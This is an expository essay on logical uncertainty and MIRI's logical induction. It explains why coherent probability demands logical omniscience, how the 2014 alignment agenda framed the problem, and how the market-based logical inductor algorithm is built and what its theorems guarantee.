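# Did logical induction remove logical uncertainty from the list of alignment difficulties?

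## Logical uncertainty and why it was counted as an alignment problem

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about logical or computational claims that the reasoner has not had the time or computing power to work out. A person can know every rule relevant to a question and still not know the answer, because applying the rules takes too long. Philosophers and statisticians have written about it since at least 1950. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, named it as a research problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Two years later MIRI researchers published a partial solution called logical induction, a computable method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and improving them over time. Later lists of alignment difficulties no longer name the problem,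 though logical induction may not be the reason.

The standard example of logical uncertainty is a distant digit of pi. Someone betting on the 10^100th digit will normally give each possible value a probability of about 1/10. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, an introduction for mathematicians, points out that this is odd, because the digit is fixed and nobody has proved that pi's digits behave statistically like random ones. The 1/10 reflects only a lack of computing power.

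A second example is a programmer who has a program's full source code and understands every line, but doesn't know whether it will output 7 because it would take a thousand years to run. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, gave a sharper example in the online discussion of a 2015 report, *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*. He described a program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shorter than a googol (10^100) symbols. The program may be simple, and it will either find a proof or find none. One of those outcomes is logically impossible, but nobody knows which.

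Logical uncertainty differs from ordinary, empirical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016), the paper that presented MIRI's partial solution, illustrates the difference with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire and runs a known algorithm. An observer may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, and thinking cannot resolve that. Or she may be unsure because the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, which she could settle by thinking, without any new observation. Most real situations mix the two kinds of uncertainty. A poker player who cannot see his opponent's cards is empirically uncertain. If he could see them and knew the rules, but could not work out in time which hands they make, he would be logically uncertain.

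Mathematicians constantly make guesses of this kind, often good ones. Yuan notes that before trying any divisors, one can reasonably assign a large number N a probability of 1/ln N of being prime, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. But mathematicians lack a general account of which guesses are good.

### Why standard probability theory leaves no room for it

The obvious place to look for such an account is probability theory, applied to sentences of a formal language. Yuan sets out the usual conditions. An assignment of probabilities P is *coherent* if

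- P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a trivially true sentence;
- P(φ) = P(ψ) whenever φ and ψ are equivalent;
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), so that the probability of φ divides between the case where ψ holds and the case where it fails.

These look harmless. Putting ⊤ for φ in the last condition, for instance, gives the familiar rule that the probabilities of ψ and not-ψ add up to 1. But suppose that the reasoner also accepts Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and gives those axioms probability 1. Then:

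1. Given the axioms, every sentence that Peano arithmetic proves is equivalent to ⊤.
2. Equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, so every theorem has probability 1 and every refutable sentence has probability 0, however long the shortest proof may be.
3. Peano arithmetic proves the output of every program that halts, since a record of the program's run can serve as the proof.
4. So if the thousand-year program will in fact output 7, a coherent reasoner already gives "it outputs 7" probability 1. The same goes for the digit of pi, because a program that halts can compute it.

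MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* states that a coherent distribution must give probability one to the output of any terminating computation. Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument. If A implies B, then A cannot be more probable than B. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, then 1+1=2 implies it, because any sentence implies every mathematical truth, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2.

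Coherence requires a reasoner to know every consequence of its beliefs already, an assumption called *logical omniscience*. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) recounts that Jaakko Hintikka identified the same difficulty in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, in 1962. In the usual systems of epistemic logic, an agent that knows φ automatically knows whatever φ implies.

A coherent reasoner can still be uncertain about sentences that its axioms leave undecided. Yuan credits Haim Gaifman with a theorem that coherent assignments accepting a theory correspond exactly to probability distributions over the theory's models, the mathematical structures in which its axioms hold. Provable sentences have probability 1 because they are true in every model, while undecided sentences can have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 because they are true in only some. A coherent reasoner's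 beliefs can therefore change when it adopts a new axiom, but not from thinking for longer.

All this depends on coherence. A technical adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that was evaluating MIRI in 2016, asked why anyone should insist on it. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, conceded that one can name one variable "φ" and another "not φ" and leave them uncorrelated. But then the names are only labels, and the resulting numbers are of no use for reasoning about logical claims. The task is to keep some but not all of the logical structure, and it is not obvious how.

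Two natural ways to weaken the coherence requirement run into trouble. The first is to require only that a reasoner be protected against "Dutch books", sets of bets on which it is bound to lose, since the classical defence of coherence is that incoherent reasoners are vulnerable to them. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the philosopher Ellery Eells for the reply that this requirement is just as demanding, because the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner does not. (The 2016 construction starts from a weaker version of this betting test.) The second is to start with a computable, incoherent distribution and correct it as proofs come in. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, the probabilities then swing wildly instead of settling, because the starting distribution contains no hypothesis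 that is consistent with all the consequences of the axioms.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem also prevents a computer from holding a fully coherent distribution over arithmetic, even if its designers are content with omniscience, as *Embedded Agency* explains. The result still obstructs the older philosophical programme of finding usable probabilities for a rich language. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that no arithmetical formula can define probabilities that give certainty to every truth of arithmetic. Replacing truth with provability makes the probabilities definable, but they remain uncomputable.

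### What Solomonoff induction covers

MIRI modelled its work on Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, the older ideal of learning from data. The theory treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where a stream of data comes from. A program n bits long starts with a weight of about 2^−n, the chance of producing it by coin flips, so shorter programs start with more weight. As data arrive, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the programs that predicted them.

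The guarantee is strong. Let π(h) be the starting weight of a hypothesis h, and score forecasts by log loss, which penalises a forecaster for giving a low probability to what then happens. However much data arrives, the Solomonoff forecaster's total loss exceeds that of h by at most log(1/π(h)), which is about n bits if h is a program of n bits.

But applying Bayes' rule requires knowing what probability each hypothesis gives to the data, and finding that out means running the program. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner has in effect run all of them, which no computer can do. The theory therefore covers uncertainty about which program is producing the data, but not about what a known program will do. MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), illustrates the gap with a box that has one input chute and two output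 chutes. Inside, a complicated Rube Goldberg machine carries a ball from the input to one of the outputs. Under standard theory, a reasoner can be unsure which machine is in the box, but a reasoner who has the blueprint can't be unsure where the ball will come out.

Soares reports that it does not work to feed mathematics to a Solomonoff reasoner as data, with each bit giving the truth value of the next sentence on some list. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many induction axioms, and the method treats them as independent, so it gives probability zero to all of them being true. The reasoner then cannot take the axioms as given, because it cannot condition on an event of probability zero. Soares acknowledges that there are many other ways to try to get probabilities for logical sentences from Solomonoff's theory.

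The gap also matters outside mathematics. A scientist who cannot work out what a theory predicts cannot tell how much the results support it. *Embedded Agency* concludes that without a way to combine logic with probability, we do not fully understand ordinary empirical reasoning either.

### What the 2014 agenda asked for

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they thought researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were working on, that were specifically relevant to aligned systems, and that nobody could safely leave to AI systems to solve. Six topics met these criteria. Four came under "highly reliable agent designs": realistic world-models (how an agent should model a world that contains it), decision theory (how to identify the best available action), logical uncertainty, and Vingean reflection (how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself). The other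 two were tolerance of human error and the specification of values.

Soares and Fallenstein posed two technical problems under logical uncertainty. The first, "Impossible Possibilities", is how a reasoner with limited powers of deduction can approximate a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories. They suggested letting it consider any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far and discard the assignment once a contradiction turns up. The second, "Logical Priors", is what probabilities such a reasoner should start from. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) had listed requirements for these probabilities, including consistency with what the reasoner knows and the ability to become confident in universal statements from their instances, and had proved that probabilities meeting all of them exist. Sawin and Demski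 then proved that no computer could even approximate the proposed prior. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a prior that a bounded reasoner could approximate and refine, but admitted that it was not yet clear which properties such a prior should or could have.

The argument for treating logical uncertainty as a problem begins with how common it is. An agent reasons under logical uncertainty when it weighs the consequences of a plan, predicts what a piece of software will do or draws out the implications of an observation. *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, Soares and Fallenstein's longer report on the topic, adds the case of a system that rewrites itself. Such a system knows its proposed successor's code but must judge how that code will behave, and everything afterwards depends on that judgement. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), no satisfactory theory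 of such reasoning yet existed.

Soares and Fallenstein used an analogy with chess to argue that a theory of logical uncertainty would help even if no one could run it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, since no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of possible moves. Building the full tree is infeasible, but the concepts of trees and backtracking let people say what a practical chess program approximates and why its shortcuts should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for general reasoning, because they thought testing alone was too weak a guarantee for a system that will meet situations its designers never imagined.

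They also expected a theory of logical uncertainty to help solve other problems on their list. For example, an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself needs to consider both "my algorithm cooperates" and "my algorithm defects", although one of these is logically impossible. Soares therefore thought a good theory of counterfactuals required a theory of logical uncertainty. An Open Philanthropy reviewer thought that progress on counterfactuals would help with logical uncertainty, but not the reverse.

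### Being capable and being understood

The claim that an AI must handle logical uncertainty to be capable is easy to confuse with the claim that its designers must understand how it does so to make it safe.

Soares wrote in 2016 that "practical advanced AI systems will almost certainly not be logic-based", but he expected any artificial general intelligence to face problems that require managing uncertainty under severe deductive limits. He even described all of AI as a problem of logical uncertainty, in which the task is to find an input that gives a large output for the function that maps a system's next action to how good the universe will be as a result. On this view, the formal sentences in MIRI's papers are a simplified setting for studying this problem. Logic was the best tool available for writing down claims like "this program outputs 7", and Soares was willing to replace it with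 a better one.

This is a claim about capability, and few people would dispute it. By itself, it gives alignment researchers no reason to work on logical uncertainty. Anyone who builds a highly capable system will have got it to guess well about the results of unfinished computations, by theory or by trial and error, and has commercial reasons to do so. Soares and Fallenstein knew that some people saw logical uncertainty as generic AI research, and they agreed that progress on it might help people build intelligent systems of any kind. They also allowed that poorly understood heuristics might be enough to reach superintelligence, but they thought it unlikely that anyone could then align the result.

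The case for calling logical uncertainty an alignment problem therefore depends entirely on the claim about understanding, which is much easier to doubt. One Open Philanthropy adviser expected future agents to be heuristic reasoners, using logic where it helps, and doubted that foundational work like MIRI's had any relevance to them. Soares replied that if a heuristic approximates a method that would not work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. This seems right, but it doesn't show that designers need the ideal method before they can trust the approximation. Soares attributed the disagreement to two other questions, which no theorem about probabilities settles: how hard it is to align a system that nobody understands in a principled way, and whether basic research can change which kind of system arrives first.

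### Three explanations of the disappearance

The first explanation is that logical induction answered the question well enough for researchers to move on. If so, lists from soon after 2016 should mark logical uncertainty as solved, or drop it with a reference to the result, while keeping the other problems from the 2014 agenda that remained unsolved, such as decision theory and Vingean reflection.

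Another possibility is that the result was too impractical to use. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". If a workable method was still needed after 2016, we would expect researchers to keep listing logical uncertainty as an open problem and to complain about how much computation the existing method required, at least until they gave up on it. But Soares had said in 2016 that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms, and that a doubly exponential running time counted as progress over methods that no computer could run at all. By that standard, slowness alone did not make the project a failure.

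Another possible explanation is that deep learning made the problem irrelevant. Systems trained on large amounts of data came to dominate the field, and a theory of ideal reasoning no longer seemed to bear on how anyone would build or check them. If this explanation is right, logical uncertainty should have left the lists as deep learning advanced, along with the other unsolved problems listed with it and without anyone announcing a solution. Evidence that trained networks handle logical uncertainty well would only partly support this explanation, because it would be evidence of capability. A network can guess well at the results of long computations while its designers have no idea when the guesses will fail.

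The best single way to tell success from irrelevance is therefore to check what happened to the problems listed alongside logical uncertainty. This check needs some care, because from 2018 MIRI researchers grouped several of these problems under the name "embedded agency". *Embedded Agency* places logical uncertainty one level down, within "embedded world-models". A list that gives only the broader name no longer includes logical uncertainty as a headline difficulty, meaning one named as its own item, even if nobody has solved or abandoned the problem.

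## How a logical inductor is built

Before logical induction, MIRI researchers had two partial methods for assigning probabilities to unproved claims. One respected logical relations, so two claims that could not both be true did not both get high probabilities. The other learned from frequencies, so it would give "this distant digit of pi is a 7" a probability of about 10%. Logical induction does both. It treats probabilities as market prices and requires that no reasonably fast betting strategy can make unlimited money from them at limited risk.

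### Two halves of the problem

Work on frequencies came first. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a minimum standard for any method of quickly assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. It uses the sequence 3↑3, 3↑↑3, 3↑↑↑3 and so on, where each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation. The first number is 3^3 = 27, the second is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. Probably nobody will ever learn the third number's first digit. But every number in the sequence is a power of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, which says that the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 30.1% for d = 1. A method passes the Benford test if it runs within a set time limit and its probabilities for "the first digit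 is a 1" approach that frequency along the sequence.

A programmer could pass the test by hard-coding the answer, 30.1%, so the report also poses a general version. It covers every sequence of provable or disprovable sentences whose truth values no fast program can distinguish from flips of a coin that lands "true" with frequency p. On each such sequence, the probabilities must approach p.

Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that passes the general test by comparing each sentence with similar ones. It tries short programs that each pick out a class of sentences containing the one in question. Among the class members it has had time to settle, it counts how many were provable. It also looks for programs that pick out a subclass with a noticeably different frequency. It then outputs the probability least contradicted by these subclasses, giving simpler programs more weight.

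In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) treated the same half of the problem as forecasting with late feedback. A forecaster sees the results of small computations and predicts larger ones, so the wait between prediction and result keeps growing. They showed that ranking forecasters by total error, the usual method, can fail when delays grow this way.

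The example uses fair coins. The first coin decides one outcome, the second decides ten, the third a hundred, and so on, and forecasters must predict all of a coin's outcomes before they see any of them. The best prediction is always 1/2, which loses 1/4 of a point each time under squared error. A "gambler" who always predicts heads with certainty loses either nothing or a full point each time, for an average of 1/2. But suppose the first three coins land tails and the fourth lands heads. After 1,111 predictions, the gambler has lost 111 points, while a forecaster who always predicts 1/2 has lost about 278. Each new coin decides more outcomes than all the earlier ones combined, so the gambler keeps regaining the lead, and comparing total errors never settles which forecaster is better.

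Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters on a thinned-out series in which each prediction comes after the feedback on the previous one. In the coin example, this leaves one prediction per coin, and the gambler's higher average loss soon becomes clear. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that EvOp converges to optimal predictions on any subsequence where at least one of the forecasters it consults is optimal. The theorem gives no guarantee if none of them is. It also assumes that outcomes are random, and applying it to fixed mathematical facts requires a further argument.

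*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) dealt with logical relations between sentences. Researchers already had algorithms whose probabilities become coherent in the limit, but such an algorithm could give a claim any probability until it found a proof. The paper added a condition that applies before then. Suppose a program can quickly write out three lists of sentences, and for every n exactly one of the three sentences in position n is provably true. Then the sum of the probabilities that the method gives those three sentences in round n must approach 1 as n grows, even if the proofs soon become far too long for the method to find.

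To meet the condition, they adapted an algorithm by Abram Demski, one of the paper's authors. The algorithm draws programs at random, with short ones more likely, and treats each program's output as a list of claims. It keeps each list unless it can find a contradiction with the axioms and the claims it has already kept. A sentence's probability is its chance of ending up among the kept claims.

Neither method achieves the other's result. Garrabrant and colleagues noted in *Inductive Coherence* that a method meeting their condition need not give the digit claim a probability of 10%, and that it was "not yet clear how to reconcile" the condition with the Benford work. The Benford report had likewise left open whether one machine could pass the general test and also converge to coherent probabilities. Neither paper proves the methods incompatible, but the algorithms suggest why one cannot simply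 combine them.

The claim-sampling algorithm rejects a list only for a contradiction. A program that claims, for each digit of pi, that it is not a 7 is right about nine times in ten, but the algorithm rejects it at the first 7. If a program makes only one claim, about a distant digit, the algorithm cannot reject it until someone computes that digit. Either way, the observed frequency of 7s does not move the probability of a 7 towards 10%. The frequency algorithm judges each sentence by its own comparison class and never checks the answers against each other, so its probabilities for "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is odd" may be inconsistent. For sentences that the axioms leave undecided, it has no frequencies to count, and Garrabrant and colleagues could not say whether its probabilities converge. Averaging the two algorithms' probabilities would make both worse.

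In logical induction, a bad frequency and a broken logical relation are both opportunities to bet.

### Proofs, prices and orders

Each day, a logical inductor receives a longer list of proved sentences and assigns new probabilities to sentences. The lists form the deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. In their standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

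On day n the reasoner gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ), a rational number from 0 to 1, which is also its probability for φ. The reasoner writes the prices down each day, which separates what it already believes from what it could work out.

A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the price is 0.75, anyone may buy or sell shares at 75 cents. A trader is a betting strategy that places an order each day, of the form

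Tₙ = c + ξ₁φ₁ + ξ₂φ₂ + … + ξₖφₖ

where ξ₁ is the number of shares of φ₁ that it buys (negative if it sells), and so on, and c is the cash that it receives or, if negative, pays. The quantities ξ are continuous functions of the prices up to and including today's. A trader builds them from prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and taking reciprocals in a way that rules out division by zero.

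For example, a trader might compare φ with "not not φ", which must have the same truth value, then buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other, in amounts proportional to the price difference. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 60 cents, the difference is $0.20, so the trader buys 0.2 shares of φ for 8 cents and sells 0.2 shares of "not not φ" for 12 cents. The payouts cancel whether φ is true or false, so the trader keeps 4 cents.

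The criterion considers only efficiently computable traders, meaning the time a trader takes to write out its order for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomials for convenience. A stricter limit on traders would give inductors that run faster but are less capable.

### When a trader beats the market

Some sentences take a very long time to prove and others have no proof or disproof at all, so a trader cannot just wait to cash in its shares. The framework instead values its holdings in every "world" that the proofs so far leave open. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", even if it breaks the laws of arithmetic in ways that no proof has yet exposed. Until the deductive process settles the 87,653rd digit of pi, that digit is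 a 7 in some plausible worlds and not in others.

In a given world W, the trader's holdings on day n are worth its cash plus $1 for each share in a sentence that is true in W, minus $1 for each such share that it has sold. Write this value as W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), and collect the values for every day n and every world W that is plausible on day n. The trader *exploits* the market if this set of values is bounded below and unbounded above. The logical induction criterion is then:

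> Prices P₁, P₂, P₃, … meet the criterion relative to a deductive process D if no efficiently computable trader exploits them relative to D.

A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion. The bettors can use only what a fast program can find, whereas the bookmaker in the classical betting test has no such limit.

The lower bound excludes traders that make money by taking ever larger risks. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that buys 10 shares of a sentence over several days while the price is low, sells them when it is high, then repeats this with 100 shares, then 1,000. It profits from every batch, but it risks a larger loss each time before it sells, so the value of its holdings has no lower bound.

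Because the definition values shares using plausible worlds instead of payouts, a trader can exploit a market without holding a share in a provable sentence. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

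The values need to be unbounded above only across the plausible worlds taken together, not in each one. Suppose the price of a sentence that cannot be disproved converges to zero. A trader can buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but the value of its holdings grows without limit in the worlds where the sentence is true. Those worlds remain plausible, so this counts as exploitation even if no proof is ever found. A logical inductor's price for such a sentence therefore can't converge to zero.

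### A trader with one dollar

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is easy to write down and can be proved by running the program on input n, but the runs take longer as n grows. Suppose also that φₙ enters the deductive process on day 10n, and that the market prices it at $0.50 on day n.

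A trader starts with $1. It spends everything on the sentence of the day, waits for the proof, and then does the same again.

| Day of purchase | Money | Shares bought at $0.50 | Day of proof | Value once proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 2 of φ₁ | 10 | $2 |
| 10 | $2 | 4 of φ₁₀ | 100 | $4 |
| 100 | $4 | 8 of φ₁₀₀ | 1,000 | $8 |

By day 10^k the trader has $2^k. At worst, in a plausible world where its latest sentence is false, it has lost the dollar it started with. The value of its trades is bounded below by −$1 and unbounded above, so the trader exploits the market.

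The patient trader has to wait in order to exploit the market. Suppose a more eager trader spends $1 every day on two shares of that day's sentence. By day 100 it has spent $100, but proofs have arrived only for φ₁ to φ₁₀, so 20 of its shares are worth $20. In the plausible world where all the other sentences are false, it has lost $80, and this loss keeps growing. The eager trader therefore doesn't exploit the market, even though every purchase eventually pays off. EvOp waits in the same way as the patient trader, counting a new prediction only after feedback on the last one.

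Now suppose the market prices each φₙ at 99 cents, which is closer to its true value. The patient trader gains only about 1% per round and needs 69 rounds to double its money, but its money still grows without limit. More generally, for any fixed ε > 0, a trader can buy φₙ only when its price is below 1 − ε and wait for each proof before buying again. This trader will exploit the market if the price is that low on infinitely many days. In a logical inductor, that can therefore happen on only finitely many days, however small ε is, so Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1. The price on day n is then nearly right, although the proof is not due until day 10n. The argument would work equally well if the proofs took 2ⁿ days, but it gives no bound on when the prices become accurate.

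Similar traders exploit the errors that the earlier methods addressed separately. If the market keeps pricing "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 20 cents and one digit in ten is a 7, a trader can repeatedly sell a share and wait for the digit before selling another, making an average of 10 cents each time. If two claims cost 60 cents each and provably can't both be true, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and owe at most $1. If no efficient trader can exploit the prices, they must eventually get both frequencies and logical relations right, at least where a fast program could have spotted the error.

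### The algorithm

The criterion is useful only if some computable sequence of prices meets it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one exists for every deductive process by writing an algorithm that produces it. Each day, the algorithm lists traders, caps their losses, combines them into a single trader, and sets prices at which that trader gains almost nothing.

To list the efficient traders, the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and, on day n, runs the program for only as many steps as the polynomial allows. It needs this limit because no general method can tell whether a program always finishes in polynomial time. If the program doesn't produce a valid order within the limit, that trader does nothing for the day. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and no others. Trader number k stays out of the market until day k, so the algorithm handles at most n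 traders on day n. Missing the earlier days changes a trader's results by at most a fixed amount, which can't stop it from exploiting the market later.

Some traders on the list will lose unlimited amounts, and these losses could cancel out a good trader's gains once the algorithm combines all the traders. The algorithm therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Suppose a copy with a $5 budget is already $3 down in some plausible world, and today's order could lose it another $8 in that world. The algorithm cuts the order to a quarter of its size, so that the copy can lose only its remaining $2, and stops the copy from trading from the next day on. A copy that stays within its budget trades exactly as the original does. With a $5 budget, the eager trader from the last example makes its final purchase on day 5, while the patient trader can keep trading for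 ever with only $2.

The algorithm runs a copy of each trader at every budget because the amount a successful trader will have to risk isn't known in advance. By definition, a trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so one of its copies has a budget large enough never to restrict its trades. The deductive process also affects this step, because proofs rule out worlds as they accumulate, which changes how much each trader could lose.

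The algorithm then adds all the orders together, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). Since that copy can lose at most $b, the most that the combined trader can lose is

Σₖ Σ_b b/2^(k+b) = (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 1 × 2 = $2.

If any copy exploits the market, so does the combined trader, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited after subtracting the other copies' losses, which total at most $2. For the tenth trader with a $5 budget, the fraction is 1/32,768, so this copy must be more than $65,536 ahead to be sure of outweighing those losses. The sum runs over infinitely many budgets, but a trader can have lost only a limited amount by day n. All copies with budgets above that limit trade alike, so a program can handle them as one.

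The last step is to set the day's prices. The algorithm knows how the combined trader's order depends on them, and the order involves only finitely many sentences. (All other sentences get a price of 0.) Consider the following rule for adjusting a set of prices:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ that the trader would buy at the old prices,

where the rule replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. It is odd to add a number of shares to a price, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, but the rule moves prices in the right direction, up where the trader would buy and down where it would sell.

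A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer states that any continuous map from a cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. Sets of prices between 0 and 1 form such a cube, and the adjustment rule is continuous because the trader's orders are. So there is at least one set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, for each sentence, one of three things is true:

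- the trader neither buys nor sells;
- it buys, but the price is already $1, and no share is ever worth more than that;
- it sells, but the price is already $0, so it gets nothing for the shares.

The trader therefore can't make a profit in any world.

Brouwer's theorem gives no method for calculating these prices, and they may be irrational. So the algorithm goes through all lists of rational prices one by one until it finds one at which the combined trader would gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever the truth values of the sentences. It can check every combination of truth values because there are finitely many sentences. The search must succeed because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so any rational prices close enough to the fixed point will do.

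The combined trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1 over all time, so it does not exploit the market. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too, so no efficient trader exploits it.

Like Shannon's idealised chess player, the algorithm succeeds by an exhaustive search that nobody would run in practice.

### A sentence about its own price

Logicians can construct sentences that refer to themselves, and a market that prices every sentence must price those too. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". No price seems right. If the price is 49 cents, χ is true and a share is worth $1, so buyers gain 51 cents. If the price is 50 cents, χ is false and a share is worth nothing, so sellers gain 50 cents.

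A trader that buys one share of χ whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise makes at least 50 cents a day at any price the market can set. The adjustment rule has no fixed point against this trader, because it sends every price below 50 cents up to $1 and every other price down to $0. Brouwer's theorem does not apply, because the trader's order jumps from +1 to −1 at 50 cents. If the framework allowed orders like this, no market could meet the criterion.

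A continuous version of this trader buys one share at 49 cents or less and sells one at 51 cents or more. At a price of p dollars between 0.49 and 0.51, it buys (0.50 − p)/0.01 shares, where a negative number means a sale. For example, it buys half a share at 49.5 cents and sells half a share at 50.5 cents. At exactly 50 cents it does nothing, so the adjustment rule leaves that price unchanged.

If this were the only trader, the algorithm would have to set the price very close to 50 cents. At 49.9 cents, the trader would buy a tenth of a share and gain about 5 cents, because χ is true at that price. On day 10 the algorithm allows a gain of at most 2⁻¹⁰ dollars, about a tenth of a cent, so the price must be within about 0.002 cents of 50. The algorithm doesn't need to work out whether χ is true, because it limits the trader's gain either way.

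Always selling would not make money, even though χ is false at 50 cents, because selling lowers the price. Suppose a second trader sells a tenth of a share whatever the price. The two orders now cancel at 49.9 cents, where the first trader buys a tenth of a share. χ is true at that price, so the seller loses about 5 cents to the buyer.

Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can read prices, since a small enough change in a price makes almost no difference to an order. This hardly restricts traders, because one that wants to buy only below some threshold can instead increase its order steeply as the price falls near the threshold, and more steeply still on later days. The full proofs in *Logical Induction* use these gradual orders in place of the abrupt ones in the proof sketches.

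With one or two traders, it is easy to see why χ has the price it does. In the full algorithm, a price balances the orders of every trader on the list so far, each with many budgets, and the search stops at the first prices that pass. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that the way a logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", and left open whether there is a more principled account of the individual steps. This matters to designers who want to understand how a system reasons, because the criterion guarantees that no efficient trader can exploit the whole sequence of prices but does not explain why the inductor gives a particular sentence a particular probability on a particular day.

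## What the theorems guarantee and what they leave open

The logical induction criterion is defined only in terms of bets, but it has many consequences for a reasoner's probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm so that a program can compute its probabilities and no efficient trader can exploit them. Those are two of the seventeen properties, and ten more follow from them. The algorithm lacks three others, and they described its status on the last two as "interesting but unclear".

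The theorems apply to every logical inductor, not just the one the algorithm produces. They assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually reveals everything that follows from them. Most of the proofs describe an efficient trader that could exploit the market if the property being proved did not hold.

### What every logical inductor does

For every sentence φ, the price Pₙ(φ) approaches a limit, written P∞(φ), as n grows. The probability of the twin prime conjecture, for example, cannot swing between 35% and 65% forever. If it did, a trader could buy a share whenever the price fell below 40 cents, sell it when the price rose above 60 cents, and make at least 20 cents each time. This trader would never hold more than one share, so it would avoid the growing risks of the trader that bought in batches of 10, 100 and 1,000. It could never be more than 40 cents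 down, and its cash would grow without limit, so it would exploit the market.

The limiting prices are also coherent. Every theorem has a limiting price of 1 and every refutable sentence a limiting price of 0. If the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ). It follows that if φ provably implies ψ, the limiting price of ψ is at least that of φ, even if the axioms settle neither. Coherence in the limit was not new, and part of it is easy to achieve. A method that prices every sentence at 0 until it is proved, and at 1 afterwards, is eventually right about every sentence the axioms can settle. It is harder to give good prices before the proofs are found.

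The patient trader, which bought each φₙ and waited for its proof, shows that logical inductors do this for patterns of theorems. If an efficient program can write out the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in order, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. If the sentences are all refutable, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0. Garrabrant and colleagues compare such a list to the conjectures of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs, and the inductor to his colleague G. H. Hardy, who begins to trust new conjectures after verifying enough of the earlier ones. The inductor will also eventually be right about sentence n² on day n, because an efficient program could equally write out φ₁, φ₄, φ₉ and so on.

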